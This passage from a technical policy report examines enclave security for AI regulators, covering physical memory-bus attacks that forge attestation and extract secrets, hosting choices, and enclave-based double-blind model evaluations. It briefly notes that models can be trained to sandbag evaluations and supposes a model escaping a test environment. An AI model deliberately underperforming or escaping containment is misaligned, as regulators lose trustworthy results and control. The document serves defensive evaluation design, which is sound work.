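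The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign forged attestation reports, and these passed Intel's own checking software, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data in SGX enclaves, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

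TEE.fail brought the method to current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. The TEE.fail team could recover an Intel machine's key after watching it sign only once. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, they extracted a signing key from constant-time code even with ciphertext hiding turned on, because that feature hides ciphertexts from the host's software but not from a device on the bus.

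The attacker also needs control of the host's software. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires a compromised operating system as well as the device. A technician who has a key to the room but no administrator rights therefore meets only one of these requirements.

### DDRop

After these three attacks, nobody had shown a device that could change what a DDR5 machine reads from memory. TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic, and DDR5's new command format blocks the method used in Battering RAM. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, published DDRop, a device that blocks chosen writes to memory. The old ciphertext stays in place and decrypts correctly, and the processor receives no error signal.

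In the earlier example, if DDRop discarded the write that changes a company's rating from LOW to HIGH, the comparison program would keep reading LOW.

The parts for a DDRop device cost $159 each in a batch of ten, excluding design and assembly. The team has released its designs, so anyone copying the device can skip most of the design work. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. DDRop runs at full speed and takes one brief visit to install, after which the attacker does everything else remotely through the host's software.

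DDRop affects TDX, SEV-SNP and Scalable SGX, the server version of SGX. Its most serious demonstrated results are on TDX. The TDX module normally clears each new page table before use. If those writes are lost, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach any address in the server's memory.

Researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and once one succeeded, the host could copy the machine's memory in readable form. The researchers then restored the original data, so the machine kept running and its attestation reports looked unchanged.

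They also started their own virtual machine and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted program. The TDX module signed the false measurement as genuine.

TDX's optional mode with 28-bit check codes prevents the first attack but not the second. The second is worse for the Cal OES archive because, like the forged AMD reports described earlier, it would let a copying program get file keys from the key service. Unlike in the AMD case, there is no newer firmware version that the verifier can require.

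Researchers had anticipated this kind of attack. *SecDDR* (2022) described how an attacker could leave stale data in memory by tampering with write commands. It proposed an encrypted check code that lets the memory module confirm each write's address and data before storing the data. This defense would require new memory modules and processors, so it can't protect machines already in service.

### What Intel and AMD promise

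Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by citing a 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues that had already placed such attacks outside the protection, and it declined to issue a CVE number. In the same statement, eleven months before DDRop, Intel thanked the security company Fortanix for reporting a potential attack with a device that replays data. Intel also recommended the check codes against attacks like Battering RAM.

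The physical attack mentioned earlier that AMD declined to fix was TEE.fail. AMD gave the same answer to another physical attack in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The DDRop team told both companies about its attack before publishing, but neither company's published limits cover customers against it.

The companies can fairly reply that they excluded physical access years before these attacks, that most intruders never get near the server, and that the original SGX shows how much guaranteeing freshness limits memory and speed. But customers tend to hear a different promise. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article, counts more than a dozen organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading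 or false. In the same article, a security veteran named Moore objects to excluding physical access "when it's the entire point".

Moore is right about the advertising, because a customer still has to trust whoever can open the case. This is disastrous for a blockchain that admits any machine with a valid attestation report, because that person is a stranger. WireTap advises such networks to stop admitting strangers' machines. A regulator is in a much better position, since it can choose the building and the people who enter it.

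### One stolen key, many false machines

A physical attack on one server can compromise more than the data on it if the attacker extracts an attestation key. Every Intel server has a provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign its attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date and used it to certify their own signing keys. They could then sign a report containing any measurement, on any computer, without a TEE.

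An attacker could do this to a server in a private garage and then pose as the Cal OES intake enclave. A developer whose verifier accepts every genuine Intel chip relies on the physical security of all of them, wherever they are.

The list of approved chips prevents this impersonation, because the garage server isn't on it. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and several blockchain projects are introducing them. But a list doesn't prevent someone from stealing secrets from a listed machine. Meta told the press that WhatsApp's extra protections would keep TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

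The TEE.fail team presented an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected chatbot that still passed Nvidia's check. If a regulator uses an AI model running on a graphics processor to read reports, the verifier must establish that the graphics processor and the enclave are in the same machine.

Secret Network added its own weakness by giving every participating machine the same master key, so the researchers could read the whole network's data after breaking one machine. If a regulator runs a key service and three standby copies, all with the archive's private key in memory, breaking any one of the four machines could expose the archive.

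Once somebody discovers a theft, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will reject its reports. A regulator that keeps its own list of accepted chips can delete the chip from it the same hour, without waiting for the manufacturer. The theft is hard to discover because a thief who has removed the device leaves no trace in later attestation reports.

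A replacement key doesn't repair the machine either. Intel could patch its processors against Foreshadow, but according to Chuang and colleagues it has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in current processors. A new key in the same unguarded room would be as easy to steal as the last one. (The software-only attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* gives a thief similar powers over one AMD series without any visit.)

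### Technicians, suppliers and governments

De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to reach a server: as an insider at the data centre, through the supply chain, or by legal compulsion.

The attacks require access to both the hardware and the host's software, so to guard against insiders, no one should have both a key to the server cage and administrator rights. This separation can fail because someone standing at a server can often restart it with their own software, and the attestation report doesn't measure the host's operating system. But a restart ends the enclave, and fitting a device under a memory module normally requires switching the server off too. The custodians of the archive key could therefore refuse to send their shares after an unplanned outage until an inspector has looked inside the server.

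A device installed before the server is delivered causes no outage. It may look like an ordinary part, since a supplier could substitute a modified memory module. Tests on delivery prove little because an interposer can stay passive until someone activates it. The regulator can make such tampering harder by buying from ordinary stock without saying what the machine is for. Spare modules need to be bought the same way, because a technician replacing a failed module will use whichever spare is available.

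Governments can order a host to open a server, and may forbid it to tell the customer. The disks hold only ciphertext, but a government that ordered the host to admit two engineers with a $159 device could obtain the reports. As with keys certified under pressure, the risk is greater for the AI Office in Brussels than for California if the Office rents machines from an American cloud company. Physical security can't keep a government out of a server on its own territory, so the practical defence is to choose the territory and the host company's nationality.

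### Four possible hosts

| Host | Who can open the server | Main danger | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer's technicians | A forged result | A machine that the regulator buys and seals; surprise inspections |
| The regulator | Its IT staff and contractors | Stolen reports; a false promise about the release rule | A second lock whose key the developers' trustee holds |
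| A commercial cloud | The provider's technicians; governments with power over it | Stolen reports | A private cage; a list of approved chips |
| A jointly watched site | No one party alone | Collusion; forced entry | Cameras whose recordings go to both parties |

If an AI developer hosts the enclave, the danger is that it will falsify the result. Theft is not a concern, because the developer already has its own report and no rival would send one there. Suppose the regulator sends a program to count safeguard failures in the developer's logs. The developer could discard the memory write that raises the count from 12 to 13, or run a different program and forge the attestation measurement. It would have a strong motive, unlimited time with the machine, and its own administrators to handle the software. Attestation from such a machine is weak evidence unless the regulator controls the machine's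 physical enclosure.

If the regulator hosts the machine, it holds all the developers' reports in one place, so the obvious danger is theft by its own staff or contractors. The regulator gains less from forging a result, because it can simply write a false summary of its findings. However, it could forge the attestation report that developers rely on, and so promise a strict release rule while running a program with a looser one. Developers who want more than the regulator's word need their own representative to monitor physical access to the machine.

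A commercial cloud probably has better guards than a government office, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. A technician there may not know which of thousands of similar servers runs the regulator's enclave, though an accomplice with access to the host's software could look it up. But Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services and develop AI models, so one of them could end up hosting its competitors' test results. Ordinary cloud customers also can't put seals on the servers.

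The regulator would do better to rent a locked cage in a commercial data centre and install its own servers there. The data-centre company would control the doors and a separate contractor would control the software, so neither could mount these attacks alone.

A **jointly watched site** adds the developers' trustee. The cage has two locks, and the regulator and the trustee each hold one key. Repairs are slower because two people have to turn up, even at night, which matters when an incident report is due within 24 hours. A backup intake enclave in an ordinary cloud could receive reports during an outage. It would put only those reports at risk, since it holds no key to the archive. The whole Cal OES design runs on a handful of servers that fit in one cage, so joint custody is affordable here, though it isn't for a cloud company's entire fleet. The key service and the analysis enclave should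 be the first to be placed under joint custody.

### Locks, seals and proof of location

The locked cage is the only one of these measures that keeps anyone out. Numbered seals on the server's case can show that someone has opened it if an inspector compares the numbers with a record kept elsewhere. Someone with enough time and matching seals can defeat the seals. Many servers have a switch that detects an open case, but its signal usually goes to software that the host controls.

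Cameras offer limited protection because fitting an interposer takes minutes and looks like replacing a memory module. Someone who doesn't run the site has to check the recordings against a list of approved repairs.

Inspectors who open the case can spot an interposer, though probably not a doctored module. Regular inspections also limit how long a device can stay in place. If five developers file quarterly and inspections happen every three months, a device on the intake server would expose about five summaries before inspectors found it. On the analysis server, it could expose every summary whose key the key service had released in that time, which is another reason to limit releases.

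Chipmakers are beginning to build some tamper protection into their products. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes such protection for the back of the silicon in AMD's Versal Gen 2 chips. These are programmable chips, not the server processors that run SEV-SNP, and protecting the silicon would not protect the wires to the memory modules.

A developer who can't visit the site needs proof that the machine is in the guarded building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. Intel suggests that owners use their platforms' certificates to show which machines they control. Both kinds of evidence depend on an organisation knowing where its machines are and reporting it truthfully.

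Timing can provide a rough check that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a machine that answers a challenge within t milliseconds can be at most

d = 200 × t / 2 km

away. An answer in 1 millisecond puts the machine within 100 km. The answer has to be that quick to be worth anything, because the 98 milliseconds that a Nitro enclave took to produce an attestation report would allow a distance of 9,800 km. Even a fast answer can't distinguish the guarded cage from a flat across the street. The list of approved chips gives better evidence if an inspector draws it up on site.

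## Running capability tests inside an enclave and reporting only the result

A regulator that wants to know whether a model can break into servers could run its own test inside an enclave and receive only the score. The developer would load the model and the regulator would load the tasks. A program in the enclave would give the model the tasks, mark its answers and release a signed result, such as "31 of 200 tasks solved". This would hide the model from the regulator's staff and the tasks from the developer's staff.

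The score has 201 possible values, so someone who stole it would learn at most about 7.7 bits. A rival could learn from it that the skill is achievable, but not how to elicit it.

### Why both sides want secrecy

The developer wants to protect the model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

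The regulator wants to keep its test questions secret, because a model trained on them can repeat memorized answers. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models, and another that found such leaks raised the scores of larger models more. If the regulator sends its questions through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read them all. Even if the developer promises not to keep them, a forgotten log could end up in later training data.

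Under Article 2 of the EU's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and modify the system's state while using the model. This access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it.

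That last power is hard to enforce on the provider's own servers. The provider switches off its own logs, and the Commission can't easily tell whether another system, such as an abuse monitor, still keeps a copy of each prompt. In an enclave, the measurement would identify the software that handles the prompts, so the Commission could check it for logging before sending any prompts. Article 2 lets the Commission specify the technical means of access, which seems broad enough to cover an enclave.

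Article 3 addresses the developer's fears about outside experts. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or expertise, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to keep information secure. These rules help, but dismissing an expert doesn't recover stolen weights. With an enclave, the expert could write the test and study the results without holding a copy of the model.

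The need for secrecy is even clearer with a classified test, such as those planned under Executive Order 14409.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system of this kind at the University of Cambridge. An audit works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a published program, creates a key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report.
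2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes all three. It runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
4. The test code produces one overall result.
5. The enclave publishes an attestation report in a transparency log.

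The attestation report binds everything together:

Sign(measurement, H(model), H(test code), H(questions), H(result))

The log would therefore show a change to any question or weight, without revealing the questions or weights themselves. When the regulator retires a test, it can publish the questions, and anyone can check that they match the old hash.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which can't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. The team therefore chose a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and quantised it to 4 bits per weight, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarisation and toxic conversations (ToxicChat). For comparison, they also ran the model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and at 16 bits on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

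| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

(Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%. It doubled the cost because Nitro splits the enclave off from a larger machine, which the customer also has to rent. Most of the expense came from running without a GPU. A test that produces a million tokens would take about six days and $58 in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. At those prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, is for ordinary processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues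 expected an enclave with a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

The loss of accuracy is more worrying for a regulator. The enclave version scored 7.5 percentage points below the GPU version on MMLU, which the team attributes to lower precision and a shorter context (the amount of text the model can consider at once). In a preparation step, an enclave shrinks the model and signs a record linking the small version to the original, so that others can accept an audit of the small version as an approximation. The record proves where the small model came from, but not that it is as capable as the original. If the small model scores too low on a test for dangerous skills, a regulator could miss those skills in the original.

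Schnabl and colleagues also list limits of their design, including the need to trust Amazon. Running the same audit on several vendors' hardware would make the result harder to fake, but a break in any one vendor's hardware would expose the model and the questions. The published protocol leaves out details a real system needs, including protection against replay. The design also relies on memory encryption to stop physical attackers, but attackers have since used interposers to defeat it on TDX and SEV-SNP, which the team names as alternatives to Nitro.

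### Pilots with AI safety institutes

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the data-sharing software PySyft, ran it on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an AMD SEV-SNP machine in Microsoft's cloud. The rehearsal used public stand-ins for the secret model and the secret test questions: GPT-2, an old and very small language model, and five rows from a set of biology questions.

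Each side first published a mock version of its asset, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real one. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving files and computing took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for an indicator, like the padlock in a web browser, that would show the checks had passed without all the technical detail.

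The first test with real secrets came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced it for Google DeepMind in August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is proprietary, and two organisations tested it:

- AVERI, an institute that works on verifying AI, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
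- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AVERI test ran on an H100 and an Intel TDX machine in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses, so more than a score left the enclave.

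The hardest problem was that Google wanted to hide parts of the software that runs Gemini, but hidden code might copy the prompts out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues solve this with an allow-list of functions from open-source libraries, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. The hidden code may call only these functions, and none of them can send data anywhere, so an evaluator can trust the code without reading it.

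Gemini relied on Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some of the code would go uninspected. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build requires a private signing key. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation report.

The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks needed only access that a cloud provider already has, so Trask and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that a provider would have to collude with the chipmaker to break an enclave. In this pilot the provider, Google, also owned the model and was the party from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. The arrangement probably protects well against a prompt accidentally entering Google's training data, but much less against a deliberate attempt by Google to read it. A neutral host and an independent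 verifier would improve the arrangement.

The team published no scores, running times or costs. NIST is now also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Signed records of each test

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes to produce the evidence for a test on a GPU. The record contains the GPU's own attestation and hashes of the model, the questions, the score and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The team used a TDX machine with an H100 and three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

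With the questions in the enclave's memory, creating the record made an MMLU test take 0.9 to 2.5% longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes. Most of the extra time was spent hashing the model, which took 10 to 29 seconds for 15 GB of weights, depending on the experiment. At those speeds, hashing a terabyte of weights would take very roughly 10 to 30 minutes, which is acceptable for a test run a few times a year.

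Data too large for memory stays on the host's disk, and the host could change a file after the enclave has hashed it. The enclave therefore hashes each item at the moment it reads it. Programs often read items in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so the team multiplied the hashes instead:

h(item 1) × h(item 2) × h(item 3) … (mod q)

Here q is a very large prime, and "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. With q = 11 and hashes of 5, 7 and 3, the product is 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 6. Each hash also covers the item's position in the file, so the host can't secretly swap two items. This method raised the overhead to between 7.7 and 11.2%. A regulator could usually use the method with less overhead, because its secret questions will usually fit in memory.

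### Protection on AI chips

A model that runs on a GPU leaves the CPU's protected memory, so the GPU needs its own protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two approaches.

Some GPUs support enclaves natively, starting with NVIDIA's H100. The GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it only in its private memory, disables debugging tools and performance counters, and signs its own attestation report. Usually an enclave on the main processor prepares the data and sends it to the GPU over an encrypted channel, as in the pilots and the PAL*M experiments. In principle, the GPU could also receive its keys directly, so that the main processor would only pass along encrypted data.

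An enclave on the main processor can still use a GPU that lacks these features, with the hardware or the hypervisor ensuring that nothing else can use it. But the data travels between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight". A regulator shouldn't accept this approach for protecting a frontier model's weights.

With two protected chips, the verifier has to check both attestation reports and rule out the borrowed-GPU attack from TEE.fail. Chantasantitam and colleagues put the GPU's attestation inside the record that the main processor signs, and rely on session keys that the two chips agree on at start-up. They verified their protocol with an automated prover, but the proof assumes the chips' pairing is secure, and they excluded physical attacks.

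The largest models need many GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. The H100s in the Google pilot had 80 GB each, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. As of 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected GPUs could not work in groups. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt the links between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested four linked B200 chips and found that encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11 to 18% and made small writes from one chip to another take about four times as long.

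How much this slows a model depends on how long its chips wait for each other. If they spend a share s of their time on transfers, and encryption makes transfers k times slower, then a task takes

(1 − s) + s × k

times as long as before. Suppose transfers take up 20% of the time. Losing 18% of the bandwidth makes k about 1.22, so the task takes 4% longer. If small writes take up 10% of the time and k is 4, it takes 30% longer. Mixture-of-experts models are the most exposed to this delay, because they send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, which often sit on different chips.

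| What ran in the enclave | Compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on Nitro (Schnabl and colleagues) | The same number of cores, no enclave | 10% slower; 2.2 times the cost |
| Safety filter and AI agent on Nitro, using outside models (Jin and colleagues) | An ordinary deployment | 25–38% slower; 18.5 times the hourly price of a typical small server |
| Work on an H100 | The same chip, unprotected | Under 5%, according to NVIDIA in 2023 |
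| Signed MMLU records on TDX and an H100 (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | The same enclave without records | 0.9–2.5% in memory; 7.7–11.2% from disk |
| Transfers between four B200s | Unencrypted links | 11–18% less bandwidth; small writes about 4 times slower |

Both OpenMined pilots quote a figure of under 5%, but neither measured it. The overheads in the table can't simply be added up because they have different baselines.

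Slower tests are unlikely to deter a regulator. A 30% slowdown would be unacceptable for a commercial chatbot, but a 10-hour test that takes 13 hours is only a small nuisance. Model size is a more serious obstacle. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step, so the method they tested can't yet handle the largest models. Each extra machine must also be guarded against physical attacks, and the organisers of the 2024 rehearsal warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak details of a model's design.

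### What an attested score does not show

**The record does not prove that the public uses the tested model.** It contains the hash of the weights in the enclave, but the developer could offer customers a different model or retrain the tested one later. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues' design also runs the public service in an enclave. The service loads the model only if its hash matches the audit in the log, and it signs each reply together with the audit result. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured an overhead of about 4 to 11% for similar records over a session of 50 prompts.

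If the developer doesn't run its service in enclaves, the Commission could use its Article 2 powers to inspect the weights on the developer's servers and compare their hash with the tested model's. This would be a spot check on machines the developer controls. The same weights can behave very differently with other instructions, tools or safeguards, so the record should include those settings.

**A test may not draw out the model's full ability.** A developer could train a model to fail a certain kind of task, and Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. A low score can also be unintentional. In the researchers' prototype, excluding answers that the marking software couldn't parse raises the MMLU score from 51.4% to 57.4%. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model because of a formatting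 problem.

The enclave should also report how many answers were refusals or unreadable. Better still, the regulator's testers could read the full answers, as AVERI's did. This gives up some secrecy, because the answers may contain dangerous instructions, and a tester with enough answers could learn a good deal about the model. I expect this to be worth the risk for dangerous-capability tests, as long as only a few testers have access.

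**That the developer ran no worse test first.** Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI company tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the best. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a developer tests 27 variants, and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

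1 − 0.9²⁷ ≈ 94%

An enclave can prevent a host from hiding runs of the regulator's own test. The questions stay encrypted until the regulator's key service releases the key, so the regulator can count the runs. The enclave should log each run before it starts. Otherwise, a host could switch off a run that seemed to be going badly and claim it never happened.

An enclave test doesn't reveal what the developer found in its own tests. The developer may have seen the model break out of a test environment in March, before it passed the regulator's test in June. The regulator would still need incident reports and risk assessments to learn about the breakout, so enclave tests can replace only some of the sensitive documents.

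### Cryptographic alternatives

Three kinds of cryptography can protect a computation without special hardware, which would remove the chipmaker and the physical attacks from the problem.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer would run the test and prove that the score came from a model with a certain hash, without revealing the weights. But the developer would see the test questions, because it has to run the model on them.

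With fully homomorphic encryption, the regulator would send encrypted questions, the developer would run the model on them without decrypting them, and the regulator would decrypt the answers. This hides the questions but doesn't by itself prove which model the developer used.

In **secure multiparty computation**, the regulator and the developer would split their secrets into random-looking shares and exchange messages at each step to compute the score together, without either learning the other's secret.

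| Method | What the parties must trust | Hides the model | Hides the questions | Speed and model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chipmaker; whoever can open the machine | Yes | Yes | Close to normal speed for models that fit on a few protected GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | Yes | No | About 15 minutes for one training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network |
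| Homomorphic encryption | The same, plus the developer's choice of model | Yes | Yes | Too slow for language models by several orders of magnitude |
| Multiparty computation | The same, plus participants who don't pool their shares | Yes | Yes | Similar problems, and the message traffic scales poorly with model size |

The VGG11 figure comes from a 2024 study cited by Chantasantitam and colleagues. It is for training, which takes more computation than answering a question, but VGG11 is also tiny compared with a modern language model. In April 2026, Bicakci still judged that zero-knowledge proofs required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered homomorphic encryption too immature for running AI models at scale. Of the four methods, only enclaves work today for testing a frontier model.

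The alternatives are more useful for small calculations, and Bicakci suggests using an enclave to run the language model and cryptography to add up the scores. Addition needs very little computing. Suppose three developers have had 12, 30 and 18 incidents and want to publish the total. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, ignoring any hundreds in the sum. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other developers.

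| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 71 | 45 | 96 | 12 |
| B's count | 8 | 60 | 62 | 30 |
| C's count | 55 | 20 | 43 | 18 |
| Column total, ignoring hundreds | 34 | 25 | 1 | 60 |

Each developer announces only its column total, and the three totals add up to 60. B has seen one random-looking piece of A's count and can't infer anything about the 12 from it. The regulator gets its total without using an enclave or holding any company's figure. But the total still has the small-numbers problem described earlier, and a developer can still enter a false number.

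## How ready the technology is for regulators

A regulator could buy or rent most parts of the system described so far. Some have been in commercial use for years, while others have worked only in a trial.

| Job | Best evidence that it works | What is missing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a document store | Large clouds rent confidential virtual machines that run ordinary software | Experience with archives that must last for years | Products in service |
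| Releasing keys after attestation | Commercial key brokers; a prototype in a NIST draft | Custody rules that rival companies accept; well-tested recovery | Products in service, but the rules need writing |
| Joint analysis of several parties' data | Two government projects, one with real data | Independent evaluation | Ready for a pilot with a small program |
| Attested model tests | Tests of one small proprietary Gemini model | Models that need many machines; code that outsiders can fully inspect | Experimental |

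### What outsiders can check in the largest services

The biggest deployments are AI features for phone users. WhatsApp's Private Processing, for example, summarises messages in enclaves on AMD SEV-SNP machines and protected Nvidia GPUs, so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four that could have left users trusting a compromised system:

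| Flaw | What it allowed | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded some settings after the measurement | A Meta insider could have made it run extra code | The enclave rejects dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware | A hostile hypervisor could have invented devices with access to protected memory | A new start-up program verifies the tables |
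| The phone believed the firmware version stated in the attestation report | Compromised old firmware could have posed as patched | The phone reads the version from AMD's signed certificate |
| The attestation report contained nothing from the phone | A thief who broke one enclave could have reused its attestation report and keys indefinitely | The attestation report includes a random number from the phone's connection |

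The third flaw undid a protection described earlier. Old AMD firmware can't sign with a newer version's key, but that helps only if the verifier checks which version the key belongs to. The last fix stopped the reuse of old attestation reports, though Sardar and colleagues later showed it doesn't prevent relay attacks.

Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones open and gave its reasons in the audit report. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks of effort on its review (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025), and a second firm, NCC Group, spent another 115 person-days on the summarisation service (CyberInsider, *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*).

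Outsiders can check part of the result because the internet company Cloudflare keeps a public log of the signed enclave software and of hashes of the model's prompts (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). But Trail of Bits noted that Meta had not achieved fully reproducible builds, so outsiders can't completely confirm what a logged hash represents.

Google's Private AI Compute, which lets phones use larger models on Google's servers, gives outsiders less to check. The phone encrypts its request to a fixed public key. One Google service checks the enclave's attestation, and another then uses the matching private key on the enclave's behalf. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 100-person-day review by NCC Group, which did not cover the underlying AMD platform. It concludes that users are well protected from a rogue administrator, but that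 Google as an organisation could still extract users' data by authorising a modified server. Google publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle any requests. As of November 2025, it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

A regulator that copied Google's design would protect reports from its own staff. But developers would have no proof of that, because the regulator's own services would do the checking.

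Apple promises outsiders the most. Its Private Cloud Compute began in 2024 on Apple's own chips, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension to Intel TDX and Nvidia processors in Google's data centres. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in that fleet. For any component that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' roots of trust, so a thief with one manufacturer's key could not impersonate the component. Apple also promises to publish all the software and give researchers access to live machines. These claims come from Apple itself, and it planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. A regulator with a few servers could easily keep a similar ledger, which would be little more than the list of approved chips.

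These services are weaker evidence that the technology is ready for a regulator's archive than their size suggests. Apple and Google designed theirs to keep no user data after answering a request, so the services don't have to protect stored files for years or detect when a database has been rolled back to an earlier version, as a regulator's archive would. They also serve many users, which helps hide each one. Google argued to its reviewers that this mixed traffic makes timing attacks difficult, but an attacker watching Cal OES's server might have only five companies to tell apart.

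Business products are closer to what a regulator needs. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine under a published policy, which lists the approved versions of the model, its instructions and the software that runs it. Google sells Confidential Space, which was used in the double-blind tests of Gemini. Trask and colleagues note that a medical platform, MedPerf, has also used it to evaluate encrypted imaging models. In the Gemini tests, Google vouched for its own machines. A regulator could avoid this by using a separate verifier run by Intel, which the version of Confidential Space assessed in 2025 supported, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* on the product.

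### Government projects with pooled data

Statistical offices have a similar problem to AI regulators, because they want totals from confidential data that companies are reluctant to hand over.

Indonesia's tourism ministry wanted to count visitors who crossed the border at places without immigration records. Foreign visitors' phones kept switching between two mobile networks, so adding the operators' counts would have counted some visitors twice. Neither operator could show the other its data without exposing customers and business secrets. In late 2018, two Estonian companies, Positium and Cybernetica, compared the operators' real data in an SGX enclave and calculated the overlap. Cybernetica's *Mobile phone data meets Sharemind HI* calls the pilot a success, but the vendors wrote the article.

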